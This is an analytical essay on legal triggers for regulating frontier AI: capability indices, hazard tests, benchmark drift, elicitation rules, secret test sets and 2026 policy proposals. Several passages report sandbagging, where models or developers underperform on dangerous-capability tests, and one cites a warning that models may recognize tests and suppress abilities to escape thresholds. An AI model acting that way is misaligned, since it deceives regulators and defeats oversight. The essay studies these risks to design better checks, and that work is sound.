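Training a model to refuse requests hides an ability without removing it, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that developers publish hazard scores from before and after they add safeguards. The paper found that companies rarely published both. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* names OpenAI's o1 as an exception.

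Developers can also hide an ability by mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that shallow unlearning, a failed attempt to make a model forget something, can leave the ability in place while the model underperforms on tests. The developer may then believe the ability is gone.

To check whether a model has lost a dangerous ability, a regulator could ask it new questions about the same subject. A model that has lost the ability should fail those too, while one trained to fail the published test may pass. Testers could also try to teach the ability back and compare the effort with what it takes to teach a similar model that never had it. If the comparison model needs 10,000 training examples and the suspect model needs only 200, the ability was probably still there. Training records are also useful evidence, because a developer that filtered out dangerous material should be able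 to show what it removed and when.

None of these checks is conclusive, and teaching the ability back is too much work to do for every model. A regulator could reserve it for models whose hazard scores are much lower than expected from their general scores or than the previous version's hazard scores. Many of those models will have low scores because the developer filtered the data properly, which the regulator should be able to confirm fairly quickly from the developer's records.

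Models may also recognize tests or underperform without instruction from their developers. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model able to suppress its abilities selectively could escape regulatory thresholds. Regulators therefore can't assume that a score is accurate just because the developer is honest.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is for the state to run the tests. In Europe, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine providers that refuse access. The detailed rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to the law firm CMS, the draft would have let the Commission require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure as well as the ordinary interface. With that much access, testers could look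 for hidden abilities instead of relying on the model's answers.

METR's higher score for Claude Sonnet suggests that outside testers can get better performance from a model than its developer reports. But outsiders also produced the faulty DeepSeek-R1 result, so a government test could be wrong too. A sensible rule would count the highest well-documented score, whoever obtained it. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, under which the regulator's result should prevail if the regulator gets substantially better performance with the methods the developer claims to have used. That would catch a false report, but not a developer who truthfully reports using poor methods.

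Elicitation rules can address poor testing methods. The European Code of Practice already requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the capabilities of likely attackers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). "State of the art" is open to dispute, so a regulator could also have the model tested with two budgets, one several times larger than the other. If the model scores higher with the larger budget, *Benchmark Contamination* recommends reporting the result as only a lower bound on its capability. The regulator could then require more testing before exempting the model.

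Penalties work only if the developer has a real chance of being caught. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that ordinary statistical tests do not account for the incentives of the companies being assessed. The maximum European fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. If it would save €20 million by escaping the European duties, cheating stops being profitable on average once the chance of the full fine exceeds about 7 percent. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million. If cheating would save it €5 million, the chance would have to exceed one in three to make cheating unprofitable. The smaller company may also attract less scrutiny.

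Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect information in response to a request. A low score from a badly run test isn't incorrect information if the provider describes the test accurately. The penalty covers that case only if the law makes adequate elicitation a duty in itself. Covering negligence as well as intent helps, because it is very hard to prove that someone set a token limit too low on purpose.

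An employee may know why somebody chose that limit. Hobbhahn and colleagues rely on whistleblowers and statistical analysis to detect training on the test questions. California's SB 53 protects employees who report violations only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who prepares ordinary benchmark results might not qualify. A law that uses a general capability index as its trigger should protect that engineer too.

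California otherwise relies on companies to disclose evidence about risks and empowers government bodies to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach but says the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. That capacity matters more if the score determines whether the law applies, because a developer that lowers its score may never have to disclose anything.

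### Secret tests and published ones

Held-out questions, which the tester keeps from developers, make scores harder to inflate or deflate. A model can't have memorized the answers, and training it to fail the published questions may not affect its performance on new ones. Even modest changes to a known test can affect scores. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 and 16 points lower on modified versions of 89 coding tasks. Some of the drop could be due to the modified tasks being harder, so a regulator should check that the two sets are equally difficult for models that have seen neither.

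Test questions are difficult to keep secret. The same paper describes an audit in which Kimi K3.1 stated requirements from a benchmark's hidden tests in 23 percent of its attempts, although its instructions did not include them. The previous version never did this. A developer can also collect questions during testing. Singh and colleagues note that companies that run their models on their own servers receive every prompt Chatbot Arena sends to those models. To prevent this, a regulator would have to test the model on government computers, get enforceable promises that the developer won't keep the questions, or use each question only once.

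The main drawback of a secret test is that developers can't check for themselves whether the law covers them. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks for this reason, although they also suggest hidden test sets to detect cheating. This is a particular problem in Europe, because a provider can't reasonably meet the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission if only the Commission can run the test.

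American developers can ask the government whether a model meets the classified cyber threshold, but *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) says agencies will share assessments "as appropriate", which doesn't give developers a right to see the result. That may be tolerable while participation is voluntary. If the duties became mandatory, developers would need an answer by a fixed deadline and a way to challenge it.

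Outsiders also need some assurance that a secret test is sound. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of private organizations hiding part or all of their evaluation process, and government secrecy raises similar concerns. The Federation of American Scientists wants to use federally funded research centers as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, so they could check the questions and scoring without making them public.

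A regulator can keep the questions secret and still publish the threshold, a description of the test and a practice set of similar difficulty. Developers could then estimate their models' scores and ask for an official test if a model is close to the threshold. A large gap between a model's practice and official scores would be a reason to investigate. For biological and chemical weapons, the practice set would have to leave out dangerous details, so developers' estimates would be rougher.

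Keeping the threshold secret would also stop developers from aiming just below it. Anthropic could not have known that 7.7 points would be enough for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But some honest developers, unsure where the threshold was, would delay harmless models or pay for unnecessary safeguards. If the regulator can run its own tests with hidden questions, publishing the threshold seems better.

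## Stability when tests and methods change

Scores also change when nobody is trying to manipulate them. In January 2026, METR replaced the set of tasks behind its time horizons, and its estimate for OpenAI's o3 rose from 94 minutes to 121. The model was nine months old and had not changed. A law with a two-hour threshold would have started to apply to o3 because METR had improved its tests.

This kind of drift has three causes. A test can become saturated, meaning that leading models score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. The people who maintain a measure can change its tasks or how they calculate the score. Testers can also run the same tasks with different software, tools or budgets. These causes often occur together, since saturation is the usual reason for a revision, but they need different remedies.

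### When a test runs out of difficulty

METR's new suite, version 1.1, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated". In May it added the warning about measurements above 16 hours, and in November it introduced much longer tasks.

When a model scores near a test's ceiling, a few tasks determine the result. METR (2026) showed this in a March research note on Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was about 12 hours. Excluding the tasks whose text is public cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes, while the same change usually moved other models' horizons by only 5 to 10 percent. Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the gap mainly reflects how much a small number of tasks can affect the estimate.

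METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record was strictly better. Failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. A trigger based on the 50 percent horizon could therefore stop covering a model because it had become more reliable on short tasks.

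Saturation matters much less for a low threshold. If a model passes nearly every task in a suite whose longest tasks take 20 hours or more, its horizon is clearly longer than two hours. A regulator could therefore keep using an old suite for a two-hour threshold after researchers have switched to a newer one, as long as the answers have not leaked. A 40-hour threshold would have been unworkable on version 1.1, which had no tasks longer than 30 hours.

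### Revised tasks and revised arithmetic

To build version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. These are some of the models it measured with both suites, with time horizons in minutes:

| Model | First suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
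| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

The new estimates mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, so METR had made no obvious mistake. But estimates for older models decreased and those for newer models increased, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. At the new rate, three more doublings would take 393 days instead of 495. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool without rigid selection criteria. A regulator could reduce this drift by writing down the selection criteria before updating the tasks.

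In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a result of up to 27 hours on yet another set of tasks. The update added longer tasks and open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. A regulator would want several models' scores on both sets before comparing that result with a threshold written for version 1.1.

Scores can change even if the tasks stay the same. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on steep curves, which lengthened the horizons of strong models. Correcting this mistake lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

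Epoch AI's index changes more often, because each new result can shift the scores of models whose own data have not changed. LeoDex reported public index scores of 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161 for Fable 5. In the data Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, the scores were 161.7 and 162.5. A threshold of 160 would have covered only Fable 5 on the earlier figures and both models on the later ones.

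The tests in the index have changed too. One version of Epoch AI's overview counts 41 benchmarks, while the current list has 59. Epoch AI also corrects for faulty questions. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43 percent of the questions in the three lower tiers had errors, so Epoch AI rescales the scores to make 57 percent the maximum. A model that answered 40 percent correctly therefore gets a score of 70 percent.

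Epoch also now counts only a model's best result on each benchmark, whatever the configuration. According to Mordi, the index previously scored different configurations separately. Taking the best of several results raises scores somewhat even if the configurations are equally good. If four runs each have a random error of 2.5 percentage points, the best will be about 2.6 points above the average. The switch alone could therefore bring a model under the law, and the effect would be largest for models that people had tested in many configurations.

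A law would also have to specify whose version of the index applies. Anthropic runs its own version with many internal benchmarks. According to a profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### The same test in a different setup

METR changed its testing software along with its tasks, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. It ran some models in every combination, so it is possible to see the two effects separately. For o3, the horizons were:

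| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| First suite | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New suite | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23 percent under the old software and by 53 percent under the new. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same under either software. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old tasks under Vivaria, the old software, but concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the overall change. A regulator that changed the tasks and software at once without these cross-checks would not know which change had affected the score.

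A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, verified a score of 100 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup. Mowshowitz, who quoted these results, also gave a standard score of 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A threshold of 75 percent in the standard setup would therefore cover Fable but not Astra, even though Astra can solve the whole test with the right software around it.

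Some of these score changes reflect real gains in capability. If someone publishes better software for an old model, its users can do more, and a higher score correctly reflects this. A revision of METR's tasks can also change the score, but it gives nobody any new ability. A law should therefore let better software bring a model under the trigger, but adjust scores to remove the effect of task revisions.

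### Converting errors into months

How much a measurement error matters depends on how fast models are improving. If time horizons double every d months, an error by a factor of f moves the date at which the best model crosses a threshold by:

shift = d × log₂(f)

With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a twofold error moves the date by 3.6 months, and a fourfold error by 7.2. Several of the errors and revisions described so far look like this:

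| Error or revision | Factor | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| METR's March correction, at its largest | 1.25 | 1.2 months |
| GPT-5's change between the first two suites | 1.55 | 2.3 months |
| Leaving out public tasks for Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.67 | 2.7 months |
| A systematic error in human working times | 2.3 | 4.3 months |
| The whole 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.5 | 13 months |

The human-time error comes from ErnestScribbler, who asked what would happen if all the timings were off by as much as individuals typically differ. The last row uses Cotra's reported interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

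For an index that rises by a steady number of points, the shift is the error divided by the yearly gain. Epoch AI estimates that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a 5-point interval covers 5/14 of a year, or about 4.3 months. For non-reasoning models the rate was 6 points a year, so the same interval covers 10 months. The index agrees fairly well with METR's time horizon, since Epoch AI observed when it launched the index that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

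These shifts are small compared with the time it takes to pass a law. If a legislature spent a year perfecting a measure to remove a twofold error, horizons would grow tenfold in the meantime. If the trigger only requires an annual report, being four months early or late hardly matters.

The shift matters a great deal if the threshold is supposed to give warning. If a regulator sets the threshold six months ahead of the expected danger, a twofold overestimate of its true level uses up more than half of that time. The shift also matters when a release can't be undone, as with published weights.

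The formula also applies only to the frontier as a whole. A finished model does not improve as the frontier advances, so if a faulty measurement puts it just below the threshold, it stays exempt until someone retests it. For its developer and anyone it could harm, the error lasts much longer than four months.

Forecasts are less certain than measurements, because nobody knows what the next leading model will score. In Epoch's September analysis, the central trend reaches 170 points at the start of January 2027. But the upper end of its 90 percent range for the next leading model passed 170 in mid-August 2026, and the lower end would reach it only around April 2027 if the line continued. A legislator choosing 170 as a threshold would have to accept an eight-month window for when a leading model might reach it.

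### Three ways to fix the threshold

A fixed score is the easiest rule to read, but it needs to specify the test version and calculation method. "A time horizon of two hours" changes meaning with every new test suite. Writing "two hours on version 1.1, using the March 2026 calculation" fixes the meaning, though the rule eventually becomes useless if the threshold is near the suite's ceiling or the tasks leak.

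With a reference model, the threshold moves with the scale. The tester runs known models on the old and new tests and rebases the threshold, adjusting it by the change in their scores. For example, the two-hour threshold on METR's first suite becomes about 2 hours 27 minutes on version 1.1, because horizons for the five newest models in METR's results table rose by a geometric mean of 23 percent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are still above the threshold and o3, at 121 minutes, is still below it, so nobody gains or loses a duty.

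The answer depends on which reference models the regulator uses. Using GPT-5 alone would give 3 hours 6 minutes, and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone would give 2 hours 9 minutes. Using several models with scores near the threshold is safer than using one. GPT-4 would be a poor choice because its horizon is a few minutes and moved in the opposite direction.

Rebasing preserves the ranking of models much better than the gaps between them. All six models in METR's table kept their rank, but Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. A rule that covered models with at least twice GPT-5's horizon would have stopped covering Opus 4.5 in January, even though the model had not changed.

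The reference models also have to remain available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others and very old models needed different software. A law that names a reference model should require the model's developer to keep a working copy for the regulator.

A frontier-relative rule avoids naming any score or model. Brundage and colleagues, for example, define frontier systems as those whose performance is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The simplest way to apply this definition is to set the threshold at the best score from a year earlier. In Epoch's September data, the threshold on 13 August 2026 would have been GPT-5's 150 points. The rule would have covered Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, at 151.0 points but not Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.97, even though the 90 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5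 runs from 148.0 to 152.7.

A rule based on distance in points has the same problem. In the same data, eight models are within five points of the leader, Claude Fable 5, and all of them come from OpenAI and Anthropic. A six-point cutoff would also cover models from Google and Moonshot. The leader's score has an interval of more than six points, so an error in measuring Fable 5 could determine whether Google has to comply.

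If progress slows, the "year behind" rule can exempt models even though nothing better has appeared. Suppose the best model scores 170 and the best a year earlier scored 156. The threshold is 156, so a model scoring 165 is covered. If no model beats 170 over the next year, the threshold still rises to 170, because that was the best score a year before, and the model scoring 165 is no longer covered. Only the leader and any models tied with it remain covered, and noise in the tests largely determines which models those are.

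Fast progress causes a milder version of the problem, because models drop out of the class while they are still useful to an attacker. OpenAI's o3 has 147 points in Epoch's data, so it was below the threshold by August 2026. It still had the same virology knowledge as when it outscored nearly all the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and better models from other companies did not remove any danger that knowledge posed.

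The argument for a moving threshold, as for a rising compute threshold, is that defenses catch up with older abilities. This argument is decent when applied to cyberattacks but much weaker for biological weapons, because a year is a short time to develop vaccines or better detection. A legislator who wants a frontier-relative rule could keep a covered model's duties in place until the regulator finds that its abilities no longer pose the danger, instead of letting them lapse automatically.

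### Hazard tests wear out too

Hazard-specific triggers are also unstable when tests and methods change. In about a year, models went from solving none of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks to solving most of them. As such tests saturate, two models with very different abilities can get similar scores, and the regulator has to write harder tests.

A regulator could borrow a rule from Epoch AI, which calculates an index for a single field, such as mathematics or software, only if a model has scores between 5 and 95 percent on at least two benchmarks in that field. If a new model failed such a check, the regulator would know to replace the tests before relying on a comparison. In the meantime, a model that scores above 95 percent should count as having the ability being tested, so that the most capable models don't escape regulation because the tests are too easy for them.

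The danger indicated by a hazard score also depends on defenses, which can change over time. Suppose a model can take over a simulated hospital network built to resemble real ones from 2026. If hospitals fix the relevant weaknesses by 2028, the model will still pass the old test but pose less danger, so a fixed threshold would be too strict. The threshold could also become too lenient, for instance if hospitals connected many more devices without securing them.

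The legal wording of a hazard-specific trigger can stay the same when the tests change. A statute could cover any model that "enables a person without specialist training to disable a hospital's network", and the regulator could replace the simulated network used in testing every year. The harm named in the statute keeps the threshold fixed, much as a reference model does for an index. A general capability index has no comparable reference point outside itself, because "155 points of ability" doesn't describe an event in the world.

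Someone still has to judge whether the new simulation is as hard as work in a real hospital. Testing the same models and human experts on the old and new versions would help.

### Who may change the test

A threshold written into a statute stays the same until the legislature amends it. California's Department of Technology makes annual recommendations on the definition of a frontier model, but it cannot change the definition itself.

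The European Commission can move faster through delegated acts. The European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object to a delegated act under the AI Act, and can extend this by another three. Time horizons would grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. If the Commission revised the tests every six months this way, a revision could be due for replacement by the time it took effect. Twice-yearly revision is realistic only if the delegated act sets the method and lets a technical body choose the tests.

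American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and respond to public comments, which often takes more than a year. They also can't automatically adopt whatever METR or Epoch publishes next, because a federal regulation that incorporates a private standard includes only the edition the government approved. That protects companies from surprises like o3's in January 2026, but it would leave the agency with version 1.1 long after the suite had stopped working for the best models.

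Expert groups can shorten the technical part of the work. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk, but the Commission makes the decision. For audits, Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger body, a nonprofit that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation and that writes standards, subject to final government approval. A similar body could maintain the tests for a trigger. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when key assumptions no longer hold. A finding that a model falls below a threshold could likewise lapse once the test behind it is saturated.

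Developers can fairly object to frequent changes, because training a large model takes months and they need to know beforehand which duties will follow. American courts can refuse to enforce rules that give no fair notice of what they require, and European courts apply a similar principle of legal certainty. The usual remedy is a transition period, in which a model is classified by the tests in force when its main training run began. But if training and preparation take nine months, models' time horizons grow more than fivefold in that period. Giving less notice for hazard tests than for general indices seems a reasonable compromise, because a developer that finds its model can help with a serious attack has reason to act even if the test is new.

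The other objection is that elected legislators should decide which companies carry heavy duties, and a technical body that can rewrite the test can change which companies qualify without a vote. In the United States, when Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. That standard has been easy to meet, but handing the decision to a private organization raises further doubts, especially if the companies it measures also fund its research.

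Rebasing could separate technical changes from political ones. Before a new test takes effect, the regulator would run a published set of reference models on it. If every model stays on the same side of the threshold, the technical body could adopt the test on its own authority, with a few weeks' notice. If any model changes sides, the test would go through the slower procedure, in which developers can comment and legislators have a right to object. With a two-hour threshold, METR's January revision would have failed this check because o3 would have changed sides, but it would have passed once the threshold moved to 2 hours 27 minutes.

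## Combining triggers and matching them to legal consequences

General capability indices and hazard-specific triggers fail in different cases. A general index can't score a biological sequence model, and laboratory trials are too expensive to repeat for every model. Rebasing can keep a threshold steady when a test changes, but it fixes neither problem. A law can combine the two kinds of trigger so that each makes up for some of the other's failures. The result depends heavily on whether a model has to meet one condition or all of them, and on the legal consequences of meeting them.

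### Vanschoren's two tiers

Vanschoren (2025) proposed a "dual-trigger" framework for the Joint Research Centre in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. Like the centre's composite index, the framework is outside advice on which general-purpose models pose systemic risk under the AI Act, and it doesn't bind the Commission.

In the first tier, every general-purpose model would take a set of cheap capability benchmarks and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps using conversations with simulated users. A model that scored below the threshold and showed no warning signs would normally need no more testing. Models above the threshold would take more expensive tests for particular risks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Models meant for sensitive fields (Vanschoren's examples are medical diagnostics and critical infrastructure) would take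 these tests whatever their general score.

This separate route into the scheme depends on the purpose a developer states for a model. A company selling diagnostic software to hospitals will state that purpose, but one that tunes a model to break into networks may describe it as a general coding assistant. The scheme would probably not cover a biological sequence model at all, because it starts from general-purpose models. The route therefore seems better suited to regulated industries than to the specialized models that worry biosecurity researchers.

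The quick tests are another weak point. They include tests for manipulation and loss of control, which Vanschoren describes as at an early stage. In one of the listed examples, OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money. This test is easy to run, but success against a chatbot is weak evidence of success against a person.

Many of the proposed safety benchmarks also measure propensity more than capability. AI Luminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how well a model resists harmful requests in 12 categories, and many models fail more than 10 percent of the time. Since refusal training can improve that score without removing the model's capability to fulfill those requests, the expensive tests would have to measure capability too.

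### Either test or both

Vanschoren would classify models on "a combination" of general capabilities and harmful propensities, which leaves open whether a model must meet both criteria or only one. For most models, the tiers effectively require both, because a model must score high enough on the general screen before anyone runs the expensive tests on it. But Vanschoren also wants safety benchmarks to catch dangerous models with weak general capabilities, which is possible only if either test is enough on its own. Under the AI Act, one criterion is enough, as a model qualifies through either high-impact capabilities or designation by the Commission.

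The choice changes the errors a great deal. Suppose there are 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. An index misses 30 percent of the dangerous models and flags 20 percent of the harmless ones. A hazard test misses 10 percent and flags 5 percent. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the expected results are:

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, of 20 | Harmless models covered, of 980 | Share of covered models that are dangerous |
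|---|---|---|---|
| Index alone | 6 | 196 | 7% |
| Hazard test alone | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Either suffices | 0.6 | 235 | 8% |
| Both required | 7.4 | 10 | 56% |

If either trigger is enough, the law covers almost every dangerous model, but it also covers about twelve harmless models for each dangerous one. If both are required, most covered models are dangerous, but more than a third of the dangerous ones aren't covered. The hazard test alone works well in this example, but someone has to run it on all 1,000 models. When the law requires both, regulators can apply the index first and give the hazard test only to the 210 models that meet the index threshold. At $200,000 per test, hazard testing would then cost $42 million instead of $200 million.

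Real tests don't make independent mistakes, since a developer can lower both scores at once by setting a tight token limit or picking the worst run. If the index misses every dangerous model that the hazard test misses, the "either" rule misses 2 of the 20, the same as the hazard test alone. A second trigger helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first, as compute thresholds and capability tests do.

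### Four invented systems

All figures in this example are invented. The index threshold is 150 on a scale like Epoch's. A model meets the hazard threshold if it either completes a simulated network attack in at least 20 percent of attempts or passes a biological design test that uses harmless stand-in molecules.

| System | Index | Hazard test | Index alone | Hazard test alone | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
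| Leading generalist | 165 | Attack succeeds 30% of the time | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small distilled model | 152 | Attack succeeds 5% of the time | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Biological sequence model | No score | Passes the design test | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Cyber-tuned model | 144 | Attack succeeds 40% of the time | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

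Requiring both covers only the leading generalist. A compute threshold would probably have covered it too, for the price of some arithmetic.

If the distilled model is cheap enough to run, an attacker can make up for its low success rate with many more attempts, so it may not be the false positive it appears to be. In that case, a hazard test with a fixed budget instead of a fixed number of attempts could have covered it. The index covers it only by luck, since no rule in the table would have applied if the model had scored 148 points.

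The sequence model's result assumes that the regulator has a test the model can take, and that the law doesn't require generality. If the only biological test were a written quiz, this model would not trigger any rule either. The cyber-tuned model would meet an index threshold of 140, but so would o3, which scores 147, and probably many other models released around the same time.

### Evidence and consequences

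A legislator doesn't have to choose a single rule for everything. The right one depends on how much it costs to be wrong. Let C be the cost of imposing a duty on a harmless model, B the benefit of imposing it on a dangerous one, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. The duty is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose that notifying a regulator costs a developer $100,000 and is worth $10 million if the model turns out to be dangerous. Notification is then justified when p is above about 1 percent. If delaying a release costs $1 billion and prevents $4 billion of expected harm, a delay is justified only when p is above 20 percent. In the example with 1,000 models, 8 percent of those covered by "either" are dangerous, which justifies notification but not a delay. Of those covered by "both", 56 percent are dangerous, which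 is enough to justify a delay as well.

| Consequence | When the measure must be ready | Triggers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Before training or early in it | Compute, a forecast index score, or a few questions about the model's purpose and data |
| Testing | Before release or extensive internal use | Any one of compute, an index, or signs of a hazardous ability |
| Limits on release | After hazard tests, before users get access | A hazard-specific trigger, confirmed by more evidence about the same hazard |
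| Halt to training | Before training or during it | Compute, or quick tests of the partly trained model |

The extra evidence for limiting a release shouldn't come from a general index. If it did, the regulator could never restrict the biological sequence model, however well it designed toxins. A repeat test by another laboratory, or agreement among outside experts named in advance, would reduce false positives without exempting specialized models. A hazard finding also shows what to restrict. If a biology test found a hazard, the developer might limit certain biological functions to verified laboratories and release everything else, but an index score of 165 doesn't show which functions to limit.

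Published weights warrant a lower standard of proof, because the developer can't withdraw them. If a delay prevents $16 billion of expected harm instead of $4 billion, the required probability falls from 20 percent to about 6 percent.

### Halting a training run

A law that halts training needs a measure that is available before the model is finished. Compute meets this requirement because the developer has to plan for it in advance. A developer can also forecast a general capability score by training several small models and extending the trend, though a sudden improvement in method can make the forecast wrong.

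During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, which testers can evaluate. Multiple-choice questions and short coding problems work reasonably well on an early checkpoint. Long agentic tasks don't, because the model hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so a time horizon measured then would be far too low. During later reinforcement learning, each checkpoint can act as an agent, and automated hacking tests become practical. A trial with laboratory novices takes a summer, which is too long for a checkpoint test at any stage.

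Suppose a model's index score rises by 5 points each time its training compute doubles, and the law halts any run that would end above 170. A checkpoint taken halfway through the planned compute scores 166. One doubling remains, so the forecast is 171, and with an error of 3 points either way, the regulator can't tell whether the run will end above the limit. If the regulator waits until 90 percent of the compute has been used, the remaining gain is only about 0.8 points and the forecast is much more accurate. But by then the developer has spent nearly all the money, and the checkpoint is almost the model that the law was supposed to prevent. The checkpoint still exists after a halt, so the law also has to require the developer to secure it and limit its internal use.

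Hazardous abilities are harder to forecast than index scores because they can increase suddenly. Even if checkpoint tests give partial credit for completed steps, a legislator who wants a halt to work reliably will probably need to back it with a compute threshold.

### Agreements between rival states

Two rival governments might agree to limit AI training while each suspects the other of cheating. General tests suit such an agreement fairly well because the answers don't help anyone build a weapon, and each side can run the tests on models the other has released.

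Hazard tests are much harder to share. A good test for biological weapons contains the practical knowledge that a weapons program would want. A simulated network shows which systems its designers worry about, and the other government could infer from a model's score on it roughly what its rival's hackers can do. The two sides could run the tests in a sealed facility that released only "pass" or "fail", but they would still have to trust that the model in the facility was the one in use and that nobody had weakened it. A government also has more reason than a company to hold a score down, because a secret military model doesn't need high scores to attract customers.

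Treaty drafts tend to use compute as the first trigger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Inspectors would check compliance largely by tracking AI chips, without needing to see the other side's models or hazard tests.

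As in domestic law, a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, but verifying what researchers work on is much harder than counting chips.

Capability tests could help the parties decide when to move the compute threshold. Every few months, the parties could run a shared index on publicly available models and lower the threshold whenever a model trained below it scored above an agreed value. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, but the scores wouldn't reflect secret progress, so the parties would still need a safety margin.

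### The American proposals of 2026

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August, argues that the legal definition of "frontier model" should change as the technology does. Congress would direct CAISI, the federal testing center, to write the definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. The article cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though the threshold was meant to cover only a handful.

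The Center wants the definition to be based on capabilities relevant to the risks and the class to stay small. These aims are compatible only while few models are dangerous. If 50 models can help a novice make a biological weapon, a definition based on that hazard has to cover all 50, while one limited to frontier models would drop most of them. CAISI would need to know which aim takes priority.

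Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, written for the think tank Third Way, makes a similar case but accepts compute as a workable proxy for now. Sexton's May list of frontier models included seven models, each from a different developer, with Mistral and DeepSeek among them. In Epoch's September data, a rule covering models within five points of the leader would have covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. People who agree on a moving definition can evidently still disagree about most of the companies it covers.

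Anthropic's proposals have changed during the year. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. It added that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models come to need less compute to train.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators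 would report such risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion mirror those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that companies must assess and report. The draft instead uses them to decide when the government may stop a release. A threshold that works well for assessment and reporting can be much too hard to prove as a condition for stopping a release. No benchmark measures deaths or dollars, so the department would need a risk model to convert a test score into either figure. Imminence is even harder to prove, because a model may have a dangerous ability for months before anyone misuses it. If the department had an 80 percent chance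 of proving each of three independent conditions, it would prove all three only about half the time.

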